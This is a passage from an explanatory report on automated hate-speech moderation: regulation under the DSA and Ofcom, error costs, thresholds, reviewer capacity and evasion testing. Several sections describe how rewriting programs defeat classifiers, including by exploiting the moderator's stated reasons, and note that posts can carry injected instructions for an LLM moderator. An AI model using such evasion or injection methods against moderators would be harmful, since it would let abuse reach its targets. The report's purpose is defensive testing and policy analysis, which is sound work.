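The disagreement over Meta's decision is partly about how much harm each kind of error does. FIRE, an American free-speech group, welcomed the change because it expects automated flagging will always produce false positives and considers human review essential. People who share this view can point out that a strict filter blocks many harmless posts for every extra hateful one it catches. Many of those harmless posts come from the groups the filter is supposed to protect, and their authors may never find out why they were blocked.

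Groups that work with the targets of hate speech argue that abuse silences people too. The campaign groups UltraViolet, All Out and GLAAD surveyed 7,000 users of Meta's platforms, mostly women and LGBTQ people. UltraViolet's *New Report Finds Increase in Harmful Content on Meta Platforms* (2025) concludes that Meta's new rules had driven vulnerable users to censor themselves. Such a survey can't show how much speech was lost. Moderation records can't either, because they include mistaken removals, which users can appeal, but not the posts that people were too frightened to write.

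The digital-rights group EFF supported the part of the change meant to reduce automated mistakes but condemned the new rules for allowing more anti-LGBTQ speech.

A simple inequality shows what the two sides would have to agree on. Let *M* be the harm of missing a hateful post and *W* the harm of wrongly removing a harmless one. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile if

extra hateful posts caught × *M* > extra harmless posts removed × *W*.

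In the example at the start, this means 50*M* > 19,980*W*, so a missed post would have to do about 400 times as much harm as a mistaken removal. Many people would accept that ratio for a credible death threat but not for a crude generalisation. This supports Meta's principle of using automation most aggressively against severe violations, but does not settle whether hate speech should count as severe. *W* is also smaller if the platform sends a post for review or shows it to fewer people instead of removing it.

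### What appeals can settle

Appeals give only an uncertain estimate of how many harmless posts a platform removes. According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), Facebook removed 923,388 items for hateful conduct in the European Union from January to June 2025, received 197,216 complaints about such removals and restored 22,804 items. The restored items equal about 12% of the complaints but only about 2.5% of the removals. These percentages are approximate because some complaints concerned earlier removals.

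If every mistaken removal led to a successful appeal, and no other appeal succeeded, the error rate would be 2.5%. If the people who appealed were a random sample of those whose posts Facebook removed, it would be about 12%. Neither assumption is realistic. Meta acknowledges that some restored posts were not removed in error and that some posts removed in error are never restored. Some people with a good case don't appeal, and others appeal against correct decisions. The person or program handling the appeal may also misread a dialect or a reclaimed slur, just as the classifier did.

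Appeals are more useful for showing where to investigate. Across all policies, Facebook later restored 5.9% of the items it had removed automatically in Slovenian, 10.7% in English and 24.7% in Maltese. A high restoration rate could mean the classifier is worse in that language or its speakers appeal more often. Checking a random sample of removals would help distinguish these explanations.

People can also appeal when a platform leaves a post up. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body, reviews both kinds of decision. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), in the year to March 2026 the centre disagreed with 35 of the 77 hate-speech removals it examined (45%) and with 1,006 of 1,433 decisions to leave reported hate speech up (70%).

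Users and organisations chose which decisions to dispute, so these percentages don't mean platforms get most hate-speech decisions wrong. The figures also leave out cases in which the platform failed to provide the content. The sample of removals is small, and the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 35% to 57%. The difference between the two rates therefore can't show which error is more common on the platforms.

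Platforms have reversed nearly 50 million moderation decisions in two years under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, according to Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years*. That is good evidence that appeals help many people, but it is not an error rate. The published totals also don't show which users were writing in a dialect or reclaiming a slur, and they can't include targets of abuse who left without reporting anything.

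## What do laws, regulators and security standards ask of automated moderation?

Platforms publish figures on appeals and restored posts in Europe largely because the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires them to. The European Union adopted this law in 2022 to regulate how online services deal with illegal content and enforce their own rules. It leaves the definition of illegal hate speech to other EU laws and to the member states. It doesn't require platforms to run classifiers, and Article 8 rules out any general duty to monitor what users post. Platforms don't lose their protection from liability just because they choose to search for illegal posts.

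### Duties under the Digital Services Act

If a classifier removes a Facebook comment as hateful, Article 17 requires Facebook to send the author a statement of reasons. The statement must include the rule or law that the comment broke, how to challenge the decision, and whether a program found the comment or decided to remove it. The same duty applies if Facebook only demotes the comment, so a platform can't lawfully hide a post from most readers without telling its author.

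These notices help evaders a little, because they confirm that an attempt failed. The Act exempts deceptive commercial content posted in bulk, so a platform need not tell a spammer which of a thousand variants it caught. There is no such exemption for hate speech. But Article 17 doesn't require platforms to reveal the classifier's score or threshold, so they can comply while withholding the signal that most evasion programs use.

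Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain about a platform's decision to remove their post or reject their report about someone else's. The platform may not decide complaints by automation alone. Qualified staff must supervise the process, which is a weaker requirement than having a person decide each case. The original removal can still be fully automatic. Small companies are exempt.

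Platforms must also publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. Most report once a year, but those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU report twice a year and break the figures down by official EU language. The Act doesn't define accuracy, and the share of correct verdicts is a poor measure when violations are rare. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* therefore argues that accuracy should mean precision and recall.

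Recall is the harder of the two to measure, because someone has to look for hateful posts among those the classifier let through. The paper proposes grouping posts by classifier score and sampling each group separately, which needs far fewer labels than a simple random sample. Disguised posts make this less reliable because they get low scores, and low-scoring posts are sampled at the lowest rate. Suppose a classifier has caught 900 hateful posts and reviewers label 1,000 of the 990,000 posts with low scores. Each hateful post they find represents 990 hateful posts in the estimate. If they find one, the estimated recall is 48%, and if they find two, it is 31%.

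The reversal rates that Facebook publishes for each language reflect only mistaken removals, so they are no guide to recall.

The largest platforms must also assess the risks their services create, every year and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Article 34 lists the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, so an assessment has to consider both missed hate speech and wrongly removed posts. The Act's closest provision to a rule on evasion requires the assessment to analyse how intentional manipulation of the service, including fake accounts and automated exploitation, affects the risks. This clearly covers a campaign whose bots rewrite posts until they pass moderation, but it may not cover one person rewording an insult.

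Article 35 lists testing and adapting algorithms among the measures platforms can take against these risks, and independent auditors check compliance every year. But no provision requires a test in which someone tries to evade the classifier, or sets a maximum success rate for evasion. The European Commission could still find a platform's assessment inadequate without such a test, and it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

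### The EU code on illegal hate speech

In January 2025, the Commission brought a revised code of conduct on illegal hate speech into the DSA framework. Its signatories include Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. Signing is voluntary, but the yearly audits of the largest platforms cover the commitments they have made under such codes.

Specialist organisations called monitoring reporters send hate-speech notices to the platforms. The platforms' main numerical commitment is to do their best to review at least two thirds of these notices within 24 hours. They also agreed to provide information about their measures against hate speech, including automated detection.

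A platform could meet the 24-hour target even if its classifier had missed every post in the exercise, because the 24 hours start when someone reports the post. If the people reporting posts included coded ones, the exercise would measure whether the platform recognises coded hate after someone reports it, but not how much the classifier finds on its own. The code of conduct also covers only illegal hate speech, which excludes many of the politely worded hostile arguments that are hardest for classifiers to detect.

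### Ofcom's codes in the United Kingdom

British law gives the regulator more power to push platforms towards automated detection. If a company has failed in its duties under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, the communications regulator Ofcom can order it to use proactive technology, meaning automated tools that look for particular kinds of content without relying on reports. Ofcom must first consider whether less intrusive measures would work, and the order must identify the publicly communicated content it covers.

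Ofcom's *Legal framework, impact assessment and glossary* lists broad duties, including proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering "priority" illegal content and to minimise how long it stays up. Stirring up racial hatred is a priority offence, so a platform that lets disguised incitement through may have a legal problem even though no rule mentions disguise.

Ofcom's codes of practice describe measures that would satisfy these duties. According to DSIT's *Online Safety Act Illegal Content Codes of Practice 2024 Explanatory Memorandum* (2024), the codes cover areas such as content moderation, user support and safety by design. A company that follows the codes counts as complying, but it may meet its duties in other ways.

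Ofcom can recommend proactive technology only if its use would be proportionate to the risk of harm. It must also consider how accurate, effective and free of bias the technology is. A tool that is easy to evade is arguably ineffective, but the law doesn't state this explicitly.

In June 2025, Ofcom proposed a large expansion of automated detection. Under the most ambitious part, relatively large platforms would look for tools to detect several kinds of illegal content, assess them against Ofcom's criteria and use the suitable ones (Smith, *Ofcom's proactive technology measures*, 2025). Ofcom's decisions of 16 November 2026 are much narrower (Ofcom, *Online Safety*, 2026).

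| Content | Proposal, June 2025 | Position, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Known child sexual abuse images | Extend matching against databases | Recommended for more services |
| New child sexual abuse images | Assess tools and use suitable ones | Detection recommended for certain services |
| Terrorist material | Match images and video against databases | Matching recommended |
| Fraud, grooming, encouraging suicide | Assess tools and use suitable ones | No detection measure announced |
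| Hate speech | No detection measure | No detection measure |

Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on tools for a broader range of harms, but has not said whether they will include hate speech. The November measures are not yet in force. Parliament has 40 days to object to them, and they take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues the codes (Murray, 2026, *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*).

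Database matching would do little against reworded hate speech. It compares files with known illegal material, so it works when people share the same image repeatedly, but each rewritten post is a new text. Ofcom also wants platforms to keep suspected illegal content out of children's recommended feeds while they assess it, which could affect hate speech. But if a post has evaded the classifier, the platform has no reason to suspect it until somebody reports it.

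Ofcom is monitoring how X handles suspected hate and terror content that users flag. *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026) announces X's first quarterly report on this. Like the figures reported under the EU code, X's figures can show slow or careless reviewing but not the classifier's miss rate.

### How accurate is accurate enough?

Ofcom's June 2025 criteria called for a judgement about quality and set no numerical limits. In draft guidance, Ofcom told platforms to understand and manage the trade-off between false positives and false negatives. Smith objects that this may be too vague to be lawful. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, people must be able to foresee with reasonable certainty whether the law exposes their post to removal. A platform that sees only the post and some data from its own service often lacks the facts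 needed to decide whether an offence took place. Smith expects decisions made without those facts to be arbitrary, even if their purpose is good.

Smith's argument is strongest for offences that depend on intent or on events outside the platform, as stirring up hatred often does. But predictability also helps evaders, who could avoid a filter if they could foresee exactly which wordings it would block. A platform can reduce this problem by publishing a precise policy and keeping the classifier's scores private, although users would then not know which permitted posts the classifier tends to flag wrongly.

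Ofcom's work on other kinds of content gives some idea of how it might judge a text classifier. It has advised the government on minimum standards of accuracy for tools that detect terrorism and child abuse content. It backed audit-based accreditation and rejected mandatory independent testing, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). Ofcom's *Technical information relating to minimum standards of accuracy* includes a template for describing a tool's purpose, its components and any human review. An auditor could use such records to check whether a developer had tested for evasion, but without a new test would learn only about the evasion methods the developer had thought of.

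Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* concerns software that matches intimate images shared without consent. It counts misses found outside the software, through user reports, complaints or sampling, which would be a sensible rule for text classifiers too. But a miss counts only if the software was meant to detect that item under its current configuration. For text, this condition might let a platform leave posts written in a new code out of its count of misses, on the grounds that nobody had yet set up the classifier to recognise the code.

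### NIST on evasion

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary technical guidance on security that deals directly with deliberate evasion. Its *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks on AI systems by what the attacker wants, knows and can do. It distinguishes evasion from poisoning, in which someone corrupts the model's training data. A moderation system that retrains on user reports is open to poisoning as well as evasion, because a group could file false reports.

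NIST treats attacks on LLMs separately. These include indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider puts instructions into material that a model will read for someone else. A post containing instructions for an LLM moderator fits this description.

NIST's account of evasion draws heavily on research with images, where an attacker makes changes too small for people to notice. A defence that withstands only such changes may offer little protection to a moderation system, because people trying to evade moderation do not need to keep their changes small.

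NIST identifies adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the kinds of defence against evasion that have held up best. The first two, whose results on text were described earlier, can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs and take more computation. Formal verification proves mathematically that no change within a set limit can alter the model's output, but it is hard to apply to large models. NIST also warns that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked effective, so it wants developers to test defences against attackers who adapt to them. For prompt injection, it advises designers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit the damage.

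### If a classifier is a security control

A security control is a safeguard, such as a firewall or a login check, that an organisation relies on to stop people who are trying to get past it. None of the EU or UK rules described here requires platforms to treat a moderation classifier as one. A platform that did so would judge the classifier by how often a specified kind of evader succeeds rather than by its recall on ordinary posts.

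Treating moderation as a security problem would also change how platforms handle failures. A disguised post that gets through would be a vulnerability, rather than one more example for the next training set as in ordinary machine learning. Someone would have to find out how widely the disguise works, fix the weakness and check the fix. Outsiders would need permission to look for such weaknesses and a private way to report them, and the researchers who audited Twitch had neither.

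The comparison with a firewall has limits. A firewall can block any connection it doesn't recognise, and the usual result is inconvenience. A moderation filter that blocked every unfamiliar expression would silence people who write in dialect or invent slang. Security staff can also usually tell whether an intruder got in, whereas reviewers may never agree whether a post was hateful.

### Three sets of recommendations

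The Oversight Board is preparing industry-wide guidance on LLM moderators. In its call for comments of 1 October 2026, the Board asks how they compare with older systems, when to pass cases to people, how to avoid bias and invented output, how well LLMs handle images and less common languages, what to tell users, and how to test and audit the systems. It will also draw on early, confidential access to Meta's own LLM system. This access should make its guidance better informed, but outsiders may not be able to check the evidence.

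The call doesn't mention deliberate evasion, although the Oversight Board knows about the problem. Its *Public Comments Portal* lists cases from October 2025 that it chose in order to explore algospeak and racism in sport. After Meta announced its move to LLMs in March 2026, the Board's co-chairs urged the company to publish the results of its red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues asked that these results show how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. This is the closest of the recommendations here to an evasion test, but it lets Meta decide how to design the test.

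CyberWell, a non-profit that tracks antisemitism online, responded to the Board's call with examples of evasion, including coded emoji, linguistic manipulation, and jokes or disclaimers that make hateful posts look harmless (CyberWell, 2026). It also reports inconsistent enforcement against accounts with large followings. The Jerusalem Post's *CyberWell publishes guidelines to ensure AI safety standards, combat hate* reports that comment sections are a particular weakness because filters assess a reply without the post it answers. CyberWell chose its examples as illustrations, so they show the kinds of disguise people use but not how often each one works.

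The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) is more worried about wrongful removals. In 2020 it wanted the automation introduced during the pandemic to be temporary. It now accepts that automation will stay, and the second part of the series by York and McSherry makes eight recommendations for governing it. They warn that, according to leaked Meta documents, the company's terrorism filters wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. This is presumably a percentage of the Arabic posts that the filters deleted, since they are unlikely to have deleted three quarters of all nonviolent Arabic posts.

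The table compares the EFF recommendations with CyberWell's *Five Steps to Improve AI Moderation of Antisemitism and Online Hate* (2026) and the position of the Board's co-chairs.

| Issue | Oversight Board co-chairs | CyberWell | EFF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of people | Use audits of real performance to guide retraining | Review complex cases, especially after violent incidents | Make the decisions that need context, and decide all appeals |
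| Outside checks | Independent oversight | Subject experts help train and evaluate models | Audits for bias, including at outside suppliers |
| Tests | Different cultures and conflict zones | Dialect, slang, irony and coded language | Less common languages, marginalised groups, conflict zones |
| Publication | Test and red-teaming results | Error rates, enforcement and appeals | Use of automation and its effect on human rights |
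| Legislation | No recommendation | No recommendation | No laws that mandate automated moderation |

All three want more transparency and some form of outside scrutiny, but they differ on how much a program should decide. CyberWell would send difficult cases to people, which implies that the LLM handles the rest. EFF wants automation to help human moderators, not replace them. If that meant people had to check every removal, a platform that removed three million posts a day would need 7,500 reviewers on duty, assuming each could check 400 a day. But EFF also endorses the Santa Clara Principles, a set of content moderation standards that allow automated removal without human review when confidence in the system's accuracy is high. EFF and CyberWell may therefore disagree only about how much confidence is enough. EFF is stricter than the DSA on appeals, because it wants people to make the decisions,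 not just supervise them.

A deeper conflict is over who decides what counts as hate. CyberWell monitors content using the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition of antisemitism, which critics say can include legitimate criticism of Israel. EFF complains that content from Palestine is systematically suppressed. A model trained on one group's labels could therefore make decisions the other considers mistakes, and better detection of coded language would not resolve this. CyberWell also has a stake in its first recommendation, because it is turning its expertise into datasets and evaluation tools for platforms.

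Clearer explanations for users, which both CyberWell and the Board favour, can conflict with security. The rewriting program in *EvoHarmBench* improved its strategy by using the moderator's reasons for each verdict. Naming the rule and the objectionable claim helps an honest author appeal, but also revealing which disguise the model detected helps an evader with the next attempt.

EFF opposes laws that mandate automated moderation, explicitly or in effect, which puts it at odds with Ofcom. The DSA's ban on general monitoring duties is closer to EFF's position, and Smith sees the British approach as moving further away from it. The disagreement is still mostly theoretical for text, because Ofcom's new detection measures cover images and other known material. That will change if the spring 2027 consultation extends them to written hate speech, where classifiers make more mistakes and people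 can reword their posts.

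## When should a classifier act on its own, and how should it be tested and run?

No law or standard described so far specifies which posts a classifier may remove before a person reviews them. To decide this, a platform needs to know how much hateful text the classifier will miss in daily use and how much harm each kind of mistake causes.

### From a test result to an expected leak

The formula used earlier for Perspective estimates how much hateful text gets through in all, disguised or not:

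total miss rate = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *u* × *a*.

As before, *m* is the ordinary miss rate, *u* the share of authors who adapt their posts, and *a* the adjusted success rate of the rewrites.

Suppose *m* is 0.2 and *a* is 0.7, which is about the adjusted rate for the stronger synonym program against Perspective in *HateBench*. If one author in ten adapts (*u* = 0.1), the total miss rate is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 25.6%. If half of them adapt, it is 48%. The classifier and the test result are the same in both cases, so a platform that doesn't know *u* can't tell how much hateful text the classifier will miss.

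Platforms rarely know *u*, but data from OpenWeb, which runs comment sections for publishers, gives a rough idea. In January 2021, OpenWeb asked users to reconsider 1.9 million comments that its software judged to break the rules. Lang's *Quality on the Open Web is on the Rise Thanks to “Nudges”* reports that 33% of these users edited the comment, 16% reposted it to test the feature, 30% posted it anyway and 21% left. So up to 49% changed their wording or probed the filter, but the share who disguised abuse must be lower, because some of the edits were sincere. OpenWeb counted 58% of the edits as immediately acceptable, but if its software made that judgement, the 58% would include successful disguises.

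The review records suggested earlier, which note whether each hateful post is disguised, would give a more direct estimate of *u*. The sample must include posts that the classifier passed. Suppose users publish 200 hateful posts a day and disguise 20 of them. With the values above, the classifier catches only about five of the 20, so a platform that looked only at caught hateful posts would estimate *u* at 3% instead of 10%. Even a proper sample gives too low an estimate if the reviewers don't recognise some of the codes. The estimate can also go out of date quickly, since users have more reason to adapt once a platform starts removing more posts.

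### A forum with two thresholds

A hypothetical forum receives 20,000 posts a day, of which 200 are hateful. One author in ten adapts, and *a* is 0.7. At a high threshold, the classifier misses half of the undisguised hateful posts and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. At a low threshold, it misses 20% and flags 2%. With evasion included, the classifier flags 93 hateful and 20 harmless posts a day at the high threshold, and 149 hateful and 396 harmless posts at the low one.

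The forum's owners decide that missing a hateful post and wrongly removing a harmless one each do 10 points of harm. A review does 1 point of harm, counting the moderator's time and the delay for the author. Reducing a post's reach prevents 60% of the harm if the post is hateful, and does 20% as much harm as removal if it is harmless. We assume for now that reviewers make no mistakes.

| Action on flagged posts | Daily cost, high threshold | Daily cost, low threshold |
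|---|---|---|
| Automatic removal | 1,270 | 4,470 |
| Hold for review | 1,183 | 1,055 |
| Reduced reach | 1,482 | 1,898 |
| No action | 2,000 | 2,000 |

For example, automatic removal at the low threshold totals 4,470 penalty points, with 510 for the 51 missed posts and 3,960 for the 396 wrong removals. That is more than twice the total for doing nothing. Holding the same posts for review has the lowest total in the table, but moderators have to read 545 posts a day instead of 113.

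The ranking changes if reviewers decide one case in ten wrongly. Automatic removal at the high threshold then has the lowest total, at 1,270 points, compared with 1,296 for review at the high threshold and 1,600 for review at the low threshold.

More evasion makes every option worse except doing nothing. If half of the authors adapt instead of a tenth, review at the low threshold worsens from 1,055 to 1,460 points, even with perfect reviewers. The increase comes from posts the classifier didn't flag, so the forum can't undo it by treating flagged posts differently.

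### When to remove, review or leave a post alone

The same reasoning works for a single post. Let *p* be the probability that the post is hateful, *M* the cost of a miss, *W* the cost of a wrong removal and *R* the cost of a review. Leaving the post up costs *pM* on average, removing it costs (1 − *p*)*W*, and an accurate review costs *R*. Therefore

- review is better than leaving the post up if *p* > *R*/*M*;
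- removal is better than review if *p* > 1 − *R*/*W*.

On the imaginary forum, moderators should review posts that have a 10% to 90% chance of being hateful. If reviewers get one case in ten wrong, they should review only posts in the 20% to 80% range. A forum with no reviewers should reduce a post's reach once its chance of being hateful hits 25%, and remove it at about 67%.

The probability that a post is hateful has to come from posts with similar scores. At the low threshold, 27% of all flagged posts are hateful, but this average combines posts above the high threshold, where 82% are hateful, with posts between the two thresholds, where 13% are.

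A classifier's score is usually not this probability. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that Google normalised Perspective's scores on a balanced set of toxic and non-toxic texts. If 95% of the posts with a certain score are hateful in a balanced set, only about 5% of posts with that score would be hateful on a site where three posts in 1,000 are hateful overall. The site therefore has to label a sample of its own posts from each range of scores to estimate the probability.

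The forum's costs are invented, but Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023), in *How do you feel?*, asked social media users to rate the decisions of a fictional platform. On a scale from −100 to 100, a missed hateful post scored −28, a wrong flag −17 and handing the decision to a person −5. With these ratings as costs, a platform should send a post to a person when the probability that it is hateful reaches about 17%, and remove it at about 71%. Lammerts and colleagues conclude in their discussion that users mind wrong flags more than misses, but their ratings show the opposite. Only 68 people used this scale, and they disagreed widely about handing decisions to a person. The ratings also measure disapproval, not the harm to the person a post attacks.

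Lammerts and colleagues then used the survey's penalties to decide which predictions from three classifiers a platform should accept, counting no benefit from correct ones. The best policy left 20–32% of decisions to people on text like the training data, and at least 98% on text from a separate but similar source. A classifier that nobody has tested on the platform's own posts should therefore not remove anything by itself.

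*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on real posts. Native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets sampled from a single day in September 2022. On average across eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any of the languages, and GPT-5.1 caught most of the hateful tweets only by flagging a great many harmless ones. But the best classifiers ranked tweets fairly well, with about half of the hateful ones in the top 3.2% of scores.

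That top group contains about 16 times as many hateful tweets as a random sample of the same size, yet only about 4% of its tweets are hateful. If the forum's classifier ranked posts equally well, the top 3.2% would be 640 posts, 100 of them hateful. The daily penalty would be 6,400 points if the forum removed them all, 1,640 if it reviewed them, and 2,000 if it did nothing. A classifier of this quality should order the review queue but not remove posts.

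Automatic removal is defensible if recent samples show that nearly all posts in a score range break the rules, in every language and for every group affected, and if authors can appeal. If the classifier makes violations easier to find but too many of its flags are wrong, it should only set the order in which moderators review posts. If high-scoring posts are hardly more likely to be hateful than others, or if most hateful authors are successfully adapting to evade the classifier, the platform should not rely on it at all and has to depend on user reports and account controls instead.

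### Four cases

A forum that wants a slur filter to remove posts automatically should check each term separately. If the forum requires at least 90% of removed posts to be abusive, it can automatically remove posts containing a term when 95 of 100 sampled posts are abusive, but moderators should review them when only 60 are. This check matters because about 59% of the posts in Chance and Chang's collection used the slur in a reclaimed sense. A precise filter will still miss spellings that aren't on its list, so it can't be the only defence.

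Implicit hate rarely justifies automatic removal. In the audit of commercial services, Perspective missed most of it but still tended to score it higher than harmless text, so a platform could use such scores to order a review queue. The platform should leave queued posts visible until they are reviewed, because most will be harmless. For the subtlest posts, user reports may be the only useful signal.

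In a coordinated raid, all of the authors may adapt. With the earlier values of *m* and *a*, the classifier would then miss 76% of their posts. Review alone can't keep up either, since reading 2,000 posts in an hour would take 20 moderators at 100 posts each. Some raids are less subtle, though, and *HateBench* cites a study of hate raids on Twitch in which 98% of the messages attacked people's identity. The forum can hold all posts from new accounts for an hour or slow down the thread under attack. These measures don't depend on wording, and they delay harmless newcomers only briefly.

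A credible threat of violence changes the calculation because missing one does so much harm. If *M* is 1,000 points instead of 10, review is worthwhile once the probability reaches 0.1%. The platform should hide the post at once and send it to an urgent queue. Automatic deletion isn't enough, because someone may need to warn the target or preserve evidence. The urgent queue has to be separate, because a low review threshold doesn't help if the threat then waits behind hundreds of insults. Twitter doesn't seem to have given threats such priority. Tonneau and colleagues found that violent hate was no more likely than other hate to be gone five months later.

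### How much can human reviewers do?

These rules assume there are enough moderators. Fortune (2017) reported that 14 moderators at the New York Times handled around 12,000 comments a day, or about 860 each, so the newspaper could open comments on only about 10% of its articles. It expected to reach 25% once Perspective helped to screen comments.

Longer review queues bring diminishing returns. *NaijaHate* (2024) estimates that moderators would find 60% of the hate by reviewing the top 1% of Nigerian tweets, about 9,200 a day, but would have to review ten times as many to find 76%. *HateDay* (2024) estimates that reviewing 1% of tweets would find only 20–40% of the hate in most of the languages and countries it covers.

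Tonneau and colleagues simulated a whole review operation. A program ranked tweets by predicted hatefulness and by engagement (likes, replies and shares) in the first ten minutes. Three moderators then checked each tweet, at 100 tweets an hour. With the number of moderators X reported in 2023, review would have prevented 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets, averaged over six languages. Review worked well in German with about 1,000 moderators, but Arabic would have needed at least ten times as many for a similar result.

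Tonneau and colleagues also estimated what better coverage would cost at a wage of $20 an hour, adjusted for local prices. Preventing 80% of engagement with hateful English tweets would take about 1.3% of Twitter's 2021 revenue, or roughly $66 million a year. Doing the same for all eight languages would take 7.9%. They conclude that hate persists because of how platforms spend their money, not because of technical limits.

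This conclusion is convincing for undisguised hate but less convincing for disguised hate. A disguise that lowers a post's score also moves it down the queue, possibly below the last post that anyone reads. The simulation used ordinary tweets, assumed that moderators acted soon after posting, and counted hateful tweets as dealt with once they reached a reviewer.

Reviewers often disagree. Three trained native speakers labelled each tweet in the study as hateful, offensive or neutral, using Twitter's policy. Their overall agreement was 0.50 on Fleiss' κ, which has the same scale as Cohen's, and ranged from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish. Commercial moderators often have only 10 to 30 seconds per decision.

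Using several reviewers reduces random mistakes. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But three reviews cost three times as much as one, so the extra two are worthwhile only if a wrong decision costs more than about 28 times as much as a single review. On the imaginary forum, a wrong decision costs only ten times as much as a review, so one reviewer is enough for ordinary cases. In practice the benefit of extra reviewers is smaller than this calculation suggests, because an ambiguous post can mislead all three.

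Human review can also harm reviewers. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company. About a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress, and a third had scores associated with clinical depression. Those who saw distressing material every day were worse off than those who saw it less often. Moderators who used the company's wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, but no less general distress.

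The survey had no comparison group, so it can't prove that moderation caused the distress. Half of the moderators who had moved from customer support said the change had improved their wellbeing. Still, a classifier that fills the queue with the most hateful posts exposes reviewers to more of them. The cost of a review should therefore include rotation to other work and time to recover, as well as wages.

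### A test before launch

A platform can turn the principle of adaptive testing into a plan:

1. Fix the thresholds, the action at each one and the result that would count as failure. On the imaginary forum, review at the low threshold is cheaper than doing nothing only if the classifier catches more than 44 of the 200 hateful posts. A total miss rate of 78% or more is therefore a failure.
2. Collect hateful and harmless posts from the platform itself, in every language it serves. Keep them out of the training data.
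3. Set a query budget based on real account limits. If the platform closes an account after three violations, report the success rate after three attempts, and after 30 for a group with ten accounts. Also let the testers practise on a surrogate model, which uses up none of these attempts.
4. Ask people who belong to the intended audience to read each successful rewrite without seeing the original. Count it only if they still find the hateful meaning.
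5. Run harmless posts through the whole system at the same thresholds, including reclaimed slurs, counter-speech and dialect.
6. Report misses and false positives separately for each language and target group.

The test needs more texts than researchers often use. With 120 texts, a measured success rate of 70% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Reducing the margin to five points takes about 320 texts. Reporting results separately for each group, with a margin of ten points, takes about 80 texts per group. Testers need the largest samples to confirm a low false positive rate. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, they must run the classifier on about 3,000 harmless posts and find no false positives.

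A threshold that works well overall can still cause many errors on texts about one group. When Becker and colleagues replaced *HateBench*'s thresholds with ones that gave the best overall F1, nearly all the detectors wrongly flagged many harmless texts about gay people. The problem didn't appear in the original results, and the team attributes it to the new thresholds.

An LLM can help to sort the rewrites, but its judgement of their meaning shouldn't be final. The LLM that Becker and colleagues used to label texts had an F1 score of 0.96 for texts about Christians but only about 0.75 for texts about Asian people. It also came from OpenAI, and OpenAI's moderation service did best on the collection it had labelled. The team suspects this is because the models are similar. A test won't reveal errors that a classifier shares with the model used to label the test texts.

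The platform should also protect its testers by limiting their shifts and letting them stop. *When Testing AI Tests Us* compares red-teamers with content moderators. Both have to read distressing material, and red-teamers also have to think of ways to make AI models produce it. People who write hateful posts for an evasion test are in a similar position.

### Checking the live system

After launch, reviewers should regularly label a random sample of the posts the classifier passed. On the imaginary forum, with the low threshold, about 0.26% of these posts are hateful, so a sample of 200 a day would contain about 16 hateful posts in a month. A count of 16 is consistent with a true monthly average of anywhere from about nine to 26, so the forum might notice if misses tripled but not if they rose by a quarter. User reports give faster warning of a new disguise, but they miss anything readers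 don't object to.

The platform should also review a sample of the posts that the system removed, because appeals don't reveal every wrong removal. For each decision, it should log the score, the threshold, the action, any later review, and the versions of the model and the policy. With an LLM moderator, the log should include the exact instructions, since a small change in wording can alter verdicts as much as a new model does. The logs will contain sensitive posts, so the platform should restrict access to the logs and delete them after a set time.

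The platform should retest the classifier after any change to the model, the instructions, the thresholds or the text-cleaning program. If a supplier runs the model, the platform may not know about a change, but it can check for one by sending the same few hundred posts every day. If their scores shift, the model has probably changed, although some LLMs' verdicts vary slightly even when nothing has changed.

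*Silent Updates* (2026) lists questions a customer can ask a supplier, including how many days' notice it gives before retiring a model, whether the old and new versions run side by side for a time, and whether it repeats its safety evaluation after an update. A moderation customer should also ask whether it can stay on a fixed version. Becker and colleagues did this with OpenAI's moderation service, testing a dated version instead of the "latest" one.

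A platform needs a fallback for when the classifier fails or goes offline. A forum could hold posts from new accounts, send posts that contain listed terms to moderators, and close comments on its most heated threads. Moderators should test the fallback for an hour on a quiet day, when a mistake would do little harm.

### The end of Perspective

Perspective shows how much can depend on a supplier. It was free and fast, covered 18 languages, and had major publishers among its users. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. It closes on 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs it, is offering no help with migration.

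Even before the closure, its users had less control than they may have realised. Hartmann and colleagues describe how Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing a change log or letting customers stay on an older version. Jigsaw announced updates only in an online group, and said it could not announce all of them there. The service also scored only the opening part of a long text, which the documentation didn't mention.

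Such updates could have large effects. In 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues used Perspective to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text snippets for testing language models. About 10,000 snippets previously rated toxic no longer were, and only 232 had changed the other way, so the number rated toxic fell by 49%. If the scores of a forum's posts had changed similarly, its automatic removals could have halved overnight, and its owners might have concluded that users were behaving better.

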